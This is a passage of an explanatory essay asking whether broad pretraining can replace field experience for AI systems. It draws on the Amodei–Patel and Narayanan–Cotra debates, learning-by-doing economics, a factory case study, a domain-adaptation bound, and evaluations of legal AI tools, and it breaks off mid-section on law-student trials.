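# Whether broad pretraining lets AI skip domain-specific deployment experience

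## The claim that general training can replace field experience

A foundation model is an AI model trained on very broad data and then used for many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. Familiar examples are the language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Companies want to use these models in hospitals, law firms, robots and offices, but researchers disagree about how much a model still has to learn after it is deployed. Some expect broad training to supply most of what a job requires, while others expect models to need long deployment experience in each field, because some of what a job requires only becomes apparent in use. Deployment experience is what a system, its developers and its users learn from using it on real cases with real consequences.

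Law illustrates the gap between general training and field experience. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers. On its first day at a firm, the same model might meet a client who describes a dispute but leaves out the important part. The partner might want the complaint drafted the way the local judge likes it, a preference nobody has written down. The model might also have to choose among several defensible strategies, and the wrong choice would cost the client money.

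Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University used the exam to make this point in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argued that the exam relies heavily on recall of subject matter, which language models are good at, and neglects skills that are much harder to test. GPT-4's successors are far stronger, but a higher score on the same exam would not answer their complaint, because it concerns what the exam measures.

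### How a model comes to know things

Training happens in stages, and much of the dispute is about which stage can do which work.

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large and varied body of data. For language models, this data is mostly text. A language model picks up some law without being taught it as a subject, because knowing law helps it predict legal documents.

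Post-training is any training of a model after pretraining. Developers may give the model expert examples to imitate, or let it attempt tasks and score the attempts. The scoring often takes place in a reinforcement-learning environment, which is a simulated workplace or tool with tasks and a grader. The training then reinforces whatever succeeded. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller body of data from one task, domain or site, as when a hospital trains a general model a little more on its own records.

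All of this changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that hold what it has learned. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts documents, examples or instructions into the prompt, and the model uses them until the session ends. Researchers call a result "zero-shot" when the model received no training or examples specific to that task, site or object. With continual learning, a system would make lasting improvements from its own experience after deployment, roughly as a human employee does. AI companies are still trying to build this.

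### The argument in steps

With those terms in hand, the case for skipping the apprenticeship runs as follows.

1. Training on broad data gives a model general skills, such as reading closely, planning, and noticing its own mistakes.
2. These skills transfer to domains that the training barely covered.
3. Whatever is peculiar to one workplace, the model can read in context, from manuals, past cases and correspondence.
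4. So the model needs little learning in the field before it does the job well.

The claim has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, the model needs no field experience and works as soon as it is installed and given the files. In the weak version, it needs much less field experience than a purpose-built system would. A single well-documented job that requires practice is enough to refute the strong version. The weak version is a matter of degree, and it could easily be true of one profession and false of another.

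The third premise implicitly assumes that somebody wrote the local knowledge down and that the model has permission to see it.

### The case for general training

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives a fairly complete defence of this claim in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026). Amodei says GPT-1, an early language model, learned from a narrow slice of text (mostly fan fiction, as he remembers it), and getting better at that slice did not help it much with other kinds of writing. Generalization arrived with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on text from across the web. He recalls giving a model a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude linear regression, though it had never seen that exact problem.

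He thinks reinforcement learning is now going down the same road. Developers began with mathematics contests, moved on to code, and are adding many other kinds of task. On his account, nobody builds these environments in order to cover every skill a worker might need. They are there to make the training broad enough for the model to generalize, as web text was for GPT-2. (Patel wondered aloud why, in that case, companies pay for environments that teach particular office tools. The dispute over purchased training has its own evidence.)

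In-context learning is supposed to cover what broad training doesn't. Amodei compares it to human learning on the job, though somewhat weaker and shorter-lived. A model can take in a million tokens, or word fragments, in one session, which would take a person days or weeks to read. He says broad training and in-context learning together "may just be enough" to produce a "country of geniuses in a data center". If they fall short, he still expects them to deliver a large fraction of it, and he sees a good chance that continual learning will follow within a year or two.

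This is the weak version of the claim, though it leaves the strong version open. Amodei has worked with these systems for longer than almost anybody, which gives his view weight, but he also runs a company whose revenue depends on the answer. The GPT-2 story is good evidence for the first premise but weaker evidence for the second, because it shows a model going from some text to other text, where it can try again without consequence. Amodei is least certain about tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel, although he reports that skills learned on checkable tasks already carry over substantially to others.

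Patel's video editors spend months learning his taste and his audience's, and he asked Amodei when a model could do the same. Amodei answered that a capable enough model would go through the past interviews, study the history of edits, read what viewers wrote online, and question Patel and his staff. This is a good answer, but much of it is field experience in a compressed form. The edit history exists because human editors made those edits and Patel reacted to them, and questioning the staff is what a new hire does in the first week. Patel's own trials with language models had stalled at about this point. They did a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, and he had no way to coach them to do better, as he would a person. Amodei's hunch, at roughly even odds, was that in one to three years an AI editor would be as good as a human one if each had worked with Patel for six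 months.

Writing for the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2026, Patel put the bet more sharply than Amodei had. Employers often say that a new hire takes six months or more to be worth the salary. Patel suggested that those months of learning on the job might fit into a model's context window, the amount of material it can hold in one session. He added a condition he calls grindability, meaning roughly that a model must be able to practise a task over and over. He considers it as important as verifiability, the ease of checking a result. Plenty of professional work meets neither condition.

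Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser to the funder Open Philanthropy, fears the claim may be true. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, her April 2025 debate with Narayanan in *Asterisk* magazine, she asked what would happen if companies trained models mostly on games, code and other simulated domains, where data is easy to collect, and the skill transferred to domains where data is hard to collect. The model would in effect be learning how to learn. She roughly estimated that after ten million repetitions on video games, a model might need 10,000 real examples of long tasks to become a lawyer, instead of ten million.

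The figures are only illustrative, but they make the weak version concrete. General training would reduce the field experience needed a thousandfold, but some would still be necessary. She believed the companies were attempting this and could succeed. For safety, she would prefer that every job require large amounts of its own data, because harms would then appear early and in smaller forms.

Many people describe AI agents (systems that carry out a task in several steps, using tools) as capable but unreliable. Cotra suspects this is because they lack one or two specific abilities: noticing and correcting their own errors, and learning from few examples. Many expect companies to make agents reliable through years of use, but much of that work may become unnecessary once a model has these abilities at human level. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, Steve Newman's commentary on the Princeton essay,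 includes a related argument that an AI which became superhuman at coding might have developed something like executive function along the way, and could then advance in other fields without much feedback. Newman attributes this argument to others, and nobody has yet shown it happening.

### The speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of the first premise. They describe computing as a ladder of generality, on which each rung reduces the work needed to get a machine to do a new task. Machine learning removed the need to write the logic of every task by hand. Large language models made it almost trivial to build a translation app. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind, learned chess within hours by playing against itself, starting from little more than the rules.

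They disagree with the optimists about work that nobody can simulate well and in which errors have serious consequences. Their example is self-driving cars, which improved through a loop much like AlphaZero's, in which better driving allowed more realistic tests, which produced better data, which produced better driving. The loop took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round could expand on the last. Booking travel or answering customers is much less dangerous than driving, but mistakes still cost enough that a company can't let an agent learn by making them in real transactions.

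Cotra took this view to mean that engineers would have to write code for every edge case, the rare situation that breaks a system. Narayanan corrected her, saying that a system can learn to handle edge cases but will often have to learn inside real organizations doing real tasks. That requires data to accumulate and someone to agree to be a test subject. Cotra had emphasized the difficulty of collecting data, and Narayanan distinguished this from the consequences of errors. He found OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, more useful than agents that shop online. A reader can fix a flawed report, whereas a wrong purchase has already cost money.

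The essay also disputes the third premise, arguing that much of an organization's knowledge is tacit: people act on it, but it isn't in any document a model could read. So the feedback loop has to run separately in each sector and, for complicated work, perhaps in each organization. Privacy concerns and rules on sharing data, in healthcare for instance, make it harder to pool what different sites have learned. Narayanan summarized the argument in a set of slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*: "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing."

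Together with Cotra's 10,000 examples, this narrows the disagreement to whether lessons from one site carry over to others. If they do, a model could gather the examples from thousands of law firms at once and would need only a short time in the field. Otherwise, each firm needs its own examples, and even a thousandfold reduction in the number required may leave years of work. Neither side has measured how well lessons carry over, and it probably varies a lot by trade.

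To show that general methods don't do away with the labour of building products, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay pointed to social media recommendation systems, which need on the order of a million lines of code around the model. That example has aged badly, because language models now write a great deal of such code. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan said that AI already writes most of the code and software engineers still have jobs. He explained this by dividing knowledge work into three layers: deciding what to do, executing it, and delivering it, which includes checking the result and answering for it. In his account, AI has compressed the middle layer, perhaps a third of the work. This is a reasonable reply on employment, but in making it he concedes that AI rather quickly took over a large piece of skilled labour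 that the essay had counted as an obstacle.

### What would count against it

Narayanan said that significant generalization from games to open-ended tasks would be evidence against the speed limit, as would convincing simulations of real work. He told Cotra that the most persuasive experiment would be to develop a real-world capability purely or mostly in a lab, such as self-driving, wedding planning, or drafting an effective legal complaint by talking to the client. He would accept an agent that was slow and too expensive to sell, as long as it was reliable, because he doesn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long. He also said it would be a big shift if a general-purpose personal assistant that worked out of the box appeared in 2025 or 2026.

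Transfer is hard to test because we can't tell whether a model has applied a skill to something new without knowing what it trained on, and the companies don't publish that. Cotra looked for good measurements of how efficiently models learn and didn't find them. Cotra also discussed an experiment in which a model learns an obscure language from a phrasebook, which at least rules out earlier exposure, but found it unsatisfying because the model never got close to fluency.

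In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, because many of the limits lie outside the AI system and a better design doesn't remove them. They noted that OpenAI was by then sending its own engineers to work with customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Because their broad thesis rests on these outside limits, it is hard to refute with laboratory results, including an impressive new release. This makes the specific tests Narayanan offered Cotra more valuable, since a laboratory could in principle pass them.

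In July 2026, he still did not seem to think his tests had been met. In his keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he again listed among the barriers the tacit knowledge of medicine and law, which people have yet to make available to models, and he predicted decades of gradual work outside the lab. He also reported his group's tests of models that three leading companies released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

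Reliability here covers several things that an accuracy score doesn't measure. An agent with 70% accuracy may always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, so a business can safely give it those, or it may fail at random on any task, which makes it close to useless for unattended work. The group also measured whether an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings, whether its failures are recoverable, and whether it can tell afterwards if it got the task right. That last ability is very nearly the one Cotra thinks is missing. If it improved sharply after training in simulated domains alone, that would strongly support her account. So far Narayanan's figures favour his view, though they come from his own group and from two benchmarks.

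Cotra's recent writing covers the other half of her hypothesis, the domains where practice is easy to get. She has since joined METR, an organization that measures AI capabilities by how long the same tasks take human experts. In January 2026 she guessed that by the end of the year the best model would complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, was already calling her software forecasts much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. AI skill is growing fast where data is plentiful, but how much of it will transfer to other domains remains a guess. Even general skill at games, the starting point of Narayanan's first test, was still a forecast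 in November 2026, when Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the following year.

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine a clear view inside the AI companies, showing AI systems running teams, handling procurement and moving large sums with little oversight. He replied that this would substantially change his views. METR has since had deep access to Anthropic to study how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the public report in November as showing that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold is overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Anthropic had said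 only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra, who did not work on the study, had not seen the unredacted report.

If she is right, the result is striking for AI research, but it is weak evidence that AI can skip field experience. Anthropic's researchers use the model all day on their own work, see where it fails, and can train the next version accordingly. A hospital that buys access to the finished model can also use it daily and see where it fails, but it usually cannot train the next version.

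## Four things learned in the field, and what might replace each

Suppose a nurse with ten years on a cardiac ward takes a job at a hospital across town. On her first morning she is clearly competent, but she can't do the work as well as she did the week before. Her deployment experience, both what she has kept and what she has lost, falls into four kinds.

She has kept her knowledge, meaning facts and rules such as what a drug does, which dose is dangerous, and which rhythm on the monitor is an emergency. Nearly all of it is in textbooks and applies in both buildings. She has also kept most of her skill, meaning her ability to perform under real conditions, such as when two patients are calling at once and a vein is hard to find. She developed that ability through practice and couldn't have learned it from lectures.

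She has lost her local calibration, her sense of how this site differs from others. The monitors here sound at different thresholds. One surgeon wants a call about every fever, and another doesn't want to be told until morning. The patients are older, so a reading that would have worried her last week is ordinary. She has also lost much of her earned trust, which is other people's reason to check her work less. Her old colleagues left difficult cases to her because they had watched her for years. Somebody on the new ward will check her work closely for a while, even if she is the better nurse, because her licence and references show only part of her record.

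With an AI system, these four things sit in different places. Knowledge and skill are in the model's weights, so every copy has them from the first day. The model's makers also have some, because they remember which failures turned up in the last version and what they did about them. Local calibration is mostly with the users, in the settings of their installation and the habits of their staff, though a model can acquire some through fine-tuning or from documents in its context. Earned trust rests with whoever decides how much checking to do, not the model. That may be the ward, the hospital's managers or, for something like prescribing, a regulator.

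| Kind | Possible substitute for time in the field | What would show that it had worked |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Text: textbooks, guidelines, manuals, case reports | Correct answers to questions that nobody had published before training ended |
| Skill | Simulated practice with scored attempts | As much success on the first real cases as in the simulator |
| Local calibration | The site's own records, through fine-tuning or in context | First-week accuracy equal to that of a system its users have adjusted for months |
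| Earned trust | Audited trials | The people responsible check less because of the trial, and errors stay as rare as the trial predicted |

Three of these tests require some time in the field. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that the only sure way to measure an application's usefulness is to build it and try it with professionals in realistic scenarios. That may well be right, but testing a system on two weeks of real cases is very different from giving it two years of them to learn the job. The strong version of the claim, that a model works as soon as it is installed, could still be true if the model needed a two-week test.

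Another difficulty with trust is that an audited trial tests one version of a model, which its maker may replace within months. A regulator can also grant permission in stages, as Utah does in its test of AI prescription renewals.

### Learning by doing and learning by using

Economists asked why practice teaches things that planning doesn't long before anyone asked it about AI. By the early 1960s they knew that accumulating machines could not explain two centuries of growth, so technology had to be improving, but their models assumed it improved over time without explaining why. In his 1962 paper on learning by doing, Kenneth Arrow complained that projecting a trend is "basically a confession of ignorance". According to Geanakoplos in *Arrow’s “Learning by Doing” and Complexity Economics*, Arrow surveyed theories of learning and concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by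 repeating old ones.

Arrow was also struck by the engineer T. P. Wright's 1936 finding that the Nth airframe of a type takes b × N^(−1/3) hours of labour to build, where b is the hours for the first. Each doubling of the total cuts the hours per plane by about a fifth, and the thousandth plane takes a tenth of the hours of the first. Such gains don't always require new equipment. At the Horndal steelworks in Sweden, as Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't* recounts, output per worker rose by about 2% a year for 15 years while the owners did little more than replace what broke.

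Wright's formula counts repetitions, which seems to conflict with Arrow's view that repetition doesn't teach. But building the same plane again probably kept turning up new problems to learn from. Kazuhiro Mishina's later analysis of the B-17 bomber supports this, since it found that learning tracked changes to the production process more closely than the number of planes built. If the same holds for AI, a million routine cases may teach a system less than a few thousand unusual ones.

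Experience of this sort also has limits. *Bounded Learning by Doing* argues that learning on any one process is fast at first, then reaches the physical limits of the process. *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard's study of Lockheed L-1011 airliner production, found that the value of past experience depreciated over time. A long record in the field may therefore be worth less than its length suggests.

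Arrow described how producers learn. *Inside the black box* (Rosenberg, 1982) describes how people learn by operating the finished product, which Rosenberg calls learning by using. *How "Learning by Doing" is Done* (von Hippel and Tyre, 1995) cites his figure that maintaining a jet engine after a decade in service may cost only 30% of what it did at the start. Users gain partly by changing how they operate the product. The rest of the gain depends on manufacturers hearing what went wrong. *A Theory of Technology Diffusion* (Mukoyama, 2003) builds on Rosenberg's idea with a model in which one user's experience benefits later buyers only through the manufacturer, which fixes the bugs.

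Rosenberg argues that designers can't find the bugs themselves partly because the systems are so complex. Engineers at Bell Laboratories admitted they had underestimated how hard it would be to program electronic telephone exchanges for every conceivable situation. Only real calls exposed the remaining faults. Rosenberg also reports an estimate that radar developers probably spent more on reliability than on all other problems combined.

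The other part is time, since problems such as metal fatigue in an aeroplane appear only after long use. Rosenberg quotes the economist William Hughes on power stations, where some problems take years of operation to show up, and building more units of the same kind doesn't reveal them any sooner. This seriously limits what a model could learn from thousands of sites at once. A thousand hospitals can supply data on a great variety of patients in a month, but not on how those patients are doing five years later. An archive can sometimes supply long-term outcomes, if somebody recorded them for earlier patients.

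### Twenty-two surprises in a factory

Von Hippel and Tyre studied how such learning happens by tracing the faults in two new machines that a large computer manufacturer had built for its own factories. One was a laser scanner that inspected the tiny dots of solder paste on circuit boards. The other was a camera-equipped robot arm that placed electronic components on those dots. Separate groups had designed the machines, and different factories used them first. When the researchers started collecting data, the first scanner had been in service for 18 months and the first arm for two years.

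Interviews revealed 27 problems that appeared after installation, seemed serious enough to repair, and had a known cause. Users or designers had known about five of these beforehand and put off fixing them. The other 22 (nine in the scanner and 13 in the arm) surprised everybody. Factory staff always noticed them first, because the machine stopped or did its job badly.

In 15 of the 22 cases, the information that would have prevented the problem already existed during the design work. In five of these, the designers didn't have it. For example, the arm's camera failed on light yellow boards because the factory had happened to send the designers green samples. The factory's staff knew that board colours varied but didn't realise that this would matter to anyone. In the other ten, the designers had the information but didn't see why it mattered. In one case, they knew that the factory used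 solder paste, but they used adhesive tape in the laboratory to avoid the cost of complying with rules on hazardous materials, so they never saw a component slide sideways off a mound of paste.

In the remaining seven cases the information did not exist yet. Five of these problems came from users who had worked with the machine for a while and wanted something different from it. For instance, operators of the arm found they had to correct component positions constantly, which meant relying on an obscure command several menus down, and they asked for an easier way to reach it. The other two came from people working on other parts of the process. Engineers made a plastic coating on the boards slightly thinner, for reasons unrelated to the scanner, and the scanner's laser began to detect the metal underneath.

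Broad training would probably have helped most with the ten problems whose causes the designers already knew, since a broadly trained system might have connected solder paste with slipping. It might also have avoided the five that came from missing information, if it had asked the factory the right questions, as Amodei expects a capable model to do with Patel's staff. Neither reading nor asking questions would have prevented the last seven. On a generous count, general ability and good access to the factory could have prevented about two-thirds of the problems.

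The count is generous because every cause looks foreseeable once somebody has found it. A circuit board has many properties, including colour, weight, flexibility and resonant frequency, and its colour mattered only because of the camera and lighting the designers had chosen. The sample is also small and comes from a single company. Still, software makers run into the same problem. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the developers of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot evidently hadn't expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns, and the chatbot behaved erratically in long ones. Long sessions are now routine for AI models, but the developers discovered the problem only after people started using the chatbot.

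Simulation lets designers make some of these discoveries in the laboratory. Airlines train pilots in simulators so accurate that the hours count as flight time. Designers can also search systematically for ways a machine might fail, reuse parts that have already worked well in service, or build in safety margins. How much of this is worthwhile depends on how serious a failure would be, and the designers of nuclear power plants do a great deal of it. The adhesive tape is a warning for anyone building a reinforcement-learning environment, because people who build simulations tend to leave out whatever is expensive to include, and a model can't practise on what they left out.

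The timing of the discoveries is encouraging for the weak version of the claim. Most of the mismatches present at installation were found within a month. Problems caused by users' learning appeared later, and von Hippel and Tyre expected these to continue, so that "one can never get it right". A short period of adjustment may be enough in a workplace that stays much the same, but adjustment will have to continue for as long as staff keep changing how they work.

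### Tacit knowledge

The factory workers could have described the yellow boards if anyone had asked, but some knowledge is harder to put into words. Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, called this tacit knowledge, and wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist can balance without being able to state the physics, and a beginner can't learn to balance by reading it. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), Polanyi described a medical student who at first sees little in a chest X-ray except the heart and ribs, but begins to see the disease after some weeks of looking at films while an expert discusses them. On this view, people learn such knowledge from one another through imitation and apprenticeship, which is why people often cite it as a barrier to automation.

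For machine learning, though, whether people can explain what they know matters less than whether anybody kept examples of it. The radiologist can't state her rule, but a model can learn from the films and diagnoses. A nurse could easily say which doctor to wake at three in the morning and which to leave alone, but no file contains this, so a model has nothing to learn it from. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about organizations is largely about unrecorded knowledge like the nurse's, and so is Friedrich Hayek's older argument about local knowledge.

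### A bound on error at a new site

For local calibration there is a theorem. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a model that learns from one population (the source domain) and then has to work on another (the target domain). One of their examples is a spam filter that learned from a group of current users' email and has to serve a new user. They proved that, for any rule h that sorts cases into two classes,

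ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The version for real data adds a term for the uncertainty of estimating d from a limited sample. The other terms mean the following.

- ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of cases at the new site that the rule gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the source error, the share it gets wrong where it was trained.
- d(S, T) is the divergence between the two domains. Take any two rules that the model could have learned, and compare how often they disagree with each other at the source and at the target. Half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of rules.
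- λ is the error of the best single rule for both places. It is the smallest total that any one rule can achieve when its source error and target error are added together.

Suppose Hospital A treats only adults, while a fifth of Hospital B's patients are children and its adults are just like A's. Suppose also that one rule would give the right answer for every patient at both hospitals, so λ is zero. Two rules that agree on every adult can disagree on every child, and therefore on 20% of B's patients but none of A's. This makes half the divergence 20%, so a model that errs on 2% of A's patients could err on as many as 22% of B's. Adding records from a children's hospital until a fifth of the training patients are children like those at B reduces the divergence to about zero. A model with 2% error on the mixed data will then have at most about 2% error at B.

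Ben-David and colleagues extended the result to many sources and showed that the guarantee can become much tighter when some mixture of sources resembles the target better than any single source does. The same reasoning underlies the hope that few workplaces will differ much from the training data of a model trained on nearly everything.

Now suppose the two hospitals have identical patients but different practices. Nurses at both calculate a warning score from vital signs such as pulse and breathing. At A, they call the emergency team when the score reaches 5. B has a smaller team, so its nurses wait until it reaches 7. One patient in ten scores 5 or 6, and the model's only input is the score.

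The divergence is zero because the patients are the same. A model that has learned A's practice perfectly makes no errors there and gets 10% of B's patients wrong. No other rule has a smaller total error, since any answer for a patient with a 5 or a 6 is wrong at one of the two hospitals. So λ is 10%, and the bound is 0 + 0 + 10%, which equals the model's actual error at B. Even with records from a thousand more hospitals, if half of them follow A's practice and half follow B's, the model will be wrong about one patient in twenty on average. *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a related bound with separate terms for covariate shift, where the cases differ, and posterior drift, where the right answers differ.

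The conflict disappears if the input identifies the hospital. A single rule can then apply 5 at A and 7 at B, and λ falls to zero. But if the model was trained only on cases labelled A, its training gives it no basis for using 7 at B. The label also makes every case at B unlike any case at A, so the bound's half-divergence term can rise to 100%, at which point the bound guarantees nothing.

B's written protocol would help the model much more. If the model has learned from many hospitals to compare the score with the threshold in each hospital's protocol, it could be right at B on its first day. But if the nurses at B actually call the team at a score of 6, regardless of the protocol, the model needs their records, or somebody has to tell it.

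These bounds are too loose to serve as forecasts. In a test on product reviews, Ben-David and colleagues found that for some pairs of domains the estimated divergence alone exceeded 50%, the error rate of a coin toss, although the bound rose and fell roughly as the real errors did. They used simple linear models. Modern networks can represent far more rules, which tends to loosen a worst-case guarantee further. Still, hospitals have measured losses of accuracy when prediction tools move to new settings, and the bound helps identify where such losses might come from.

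It also separates what a vendor can check in advance from what the vendor can't. The vendor can estimate the divergence without knowing the right answer for any case at the new site, by training a second model to tell the old site's cases from the new site's. If that model does little better than chance, the two sets of cases are probably similar.

Estimating λ does require right answers from the new site. Ben-David and colleagues point out that anyone with enough of them to estimate it accurately wouldn't need to adapt a model from elsewhere. They treated λ as negligible for the reviews, which is reasonable where people use much the same words for praise, and much the same words for complaint, whatever the product. A hospital can't safely make that assumption about its own practices. Somebody has to compare the model's answers with the right ones for that hospital's patients, and the ward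 needs the same comparison before it has good reason to check the model less.

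## From the bar exam to legal work

Law is a favourable case for general training. Courts publish their decisions, legislatures publish statutes, and commercial publishers sell guides to both, so a model can read far more law than any lawyer has. If a model needs years of field experience even in law, it will probably need it in most other professions.

### GPT-4 and the Uniform Bar Exam

The Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, takes 12 hours over two days and is scored out of 400 points. Half the points come from 200 multiple-choice questions, and the rest from six essays and two longer drafting tasks. For the drafting tasks, candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of legal materials.

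In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam*, Katz, Bommarito and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 all three parts of the exam. OpenAI checked the questions against the model's training data and found none of them there. GPT-4 got 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions right, compared with a student average of 68% and 49.2% for an early version of ChatGPT. Two of the authors, a law professor and a licensed attorney, graded the written answers and gave them an average of 4.2 out of 6, where four is usually a pass. GPT-4's total score was 297, and most states that use the exam require between 260 and 270.

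The drafting tasks bear most directly on the claim that a model can pick up local rules in context. They are set in imaginary states, and the instructions warn candidates not to assume that a familiar-looking case is the one they have read before. GPT-4 had to set aside the law it had learned in training and work from the documents in the prompt. The researchers expected this to cause trouble and were somewhat surprised when it mostly didn't. This is decent early evidence for in-context learning, although the documents contained all the law the task required, and the researchers gave the model one sub-question at a time.

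At least one of the authors was affiliated with Casetext, a legal software company. LawNext's *GPT takes the bar exam again* (2023) reported that Casetext had recently launched CoCounsel, a legal assistant that ran on GPT-4. A good exam result therefore also helped advertise Casetext's product.

OpenAI put this score in the top 10%. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, Martínez (2024) looked for the source of that figure. OpenAI's technical report gave none, but the figure roughly matched a chart of scores from the February 2019 exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February had failed it in July, so they are a weak comparison group. The same score was at about the 68th percentile on the chart for a July exam. Martínez then estimated where GPT-4 would stand among people taking the exam for the first time, and among those who passed.

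| Compared with | Overall | Multiple choice | Essays and drafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone taking the July exam | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| People taking it for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

His abstract gives the overall figure among those who passed as 48th rather than 45th. The last two rows assume that scores follow a bell curve. The 15th percentile is probably a little low, because he counted only people who scored at least 135 on the essays, and some lawyers pass with less by doing well on multiple choice. VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?* reports that the original researchers rejected his conclusion.

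When Martínez reran the multiple-choice section, GPT-4 scored 75.6%, almost exactly the original result. He had less confidence in the written scores. The graders had no official rubric and no training in marking this exam, and they knew they were reading a model's answers. If they were nine points too generous, GPT-4's written work would drop from the 42nd to the 24th percentile among first-time candidates.

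None of this casts serious doubt on the pass. GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored at about the 2nd percentile among first-time candidates, so one generation of general training produced a large gain in legal knowledge.

### What the exam leaves out

The exam gives candidates the facts, whereas a lawyer has to get them from a client who may not know which ones matter. It tests general law rather than the law of a particular state. Candidates don't have to check whether a case is still good law, because the examiners have chosen the materials. They also have no client who would rather settle than win, and nobody is accountable for the document afterwards.

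Examiners can leave all this out for human candidates because most have spent seven years at university, and someone who has learned that much law has usually picked up other abilities too. That inference is much less safe for a model. As Martínez points out, GPT-4 also takes a closed-book exam with much of the reference material effectively stored in its weights. Medical licensing exams raise the same problem.

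Tests closer to practice are harder to mark. Narayanan and Kapoor noted in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that sorting legal requests by area of law has clear right answers, while preparing a filing does not, because reasonable lawyers disagree about strategy. Legal research is somewhere in between, because an expert can usually tell whether an answer is right, but it may take a while.

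### Research tools with a law library attached

By early 2024, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two companies that dominate American legal research, were selling chatbots connected to their own libraries. The chatbots used retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a database for relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. The companies said this dealt with hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

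*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 202 questions, which the researchers registered publicly before the evaluation. Eighty were general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation. Another 70 had answers that depended on place or date, such as questions about disagreements between federal appeals courts. The rest asked for simple facts or contained a false premise. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

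LexisNexis's tool answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about one in six. Thomson Reuters's Westlaw AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on a third. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, has a much smaller library. It hallucinated about as often as LexisNexis's tool and failed to give a complete, sourced answer to 62% of the questions. All three hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no library.

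Many of the errors were misreadings of real cases. One Westlaw answer stated that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the Supreme Court of the United States on a matter of federal law, which a state court cannot do. Another attributed the defendant's position to the court, which had only described it. LexisNexis's tool presented a decision as good law and cited as support the case that had overturned it.

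Magesh and colleagues compared the answers with the documents each tool found. Poor search contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from LexisNexis's tool. Westlaw's tool often found documents that looked relevant, but faulty reasoning about them contributed to 61% of its hallucinated answers. Even searching requires legal skill. One question asked whether a court should grant an airline's motion to dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash. The issue was negligence, but the tool Ask Practical Law AI retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

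Avoiding these mistakes didn't require time at a particular firm. The LexisNexis and Westlaw tools in principle had access to all the documents they needed, so their failures were in knowledge and skill, which better training ought to improve. The researchers deliberately chose difficult questions, so their rates don't estimate how often a lawyer would encounter an error in ordinary use. The tests date from March to May 2024, so the results may be outdated, but UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still gave the 17% to 33% range in the present tense in June 2026.

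The study's findings about checking have held up better. To catch a misread case, a lawyer has to open it, read it and compare it with the claim, and doing this for every sentence uses up much of the time the tool saved. Westlaw's tool also tended to state rules from overruled cases without citing them. The researchers suspected that, after the model wrote a sentence, a safety feature hid any citations to cases marked as bad law, which are the ones a lawyer most needs to see.

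### Law students with and without AI

A tool that makes many mistakes can still improve a lawyer's work if the lawyer catches them. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly assigned law students to do realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4 and graded the results blind. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but their analysis improved only slightly and unevenly.

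Schwarcz and a new group of colleagues then ran a trial of two newer tools, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering*. They tested o1-preview, a general OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, a retrieval tool that vLex sells to lawyers. According to the Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students from Michigan and Minnesota each did six tasks, two with each tool and two without AI. The tasks included writing an email to a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), described them as typical of a junior associate's work.

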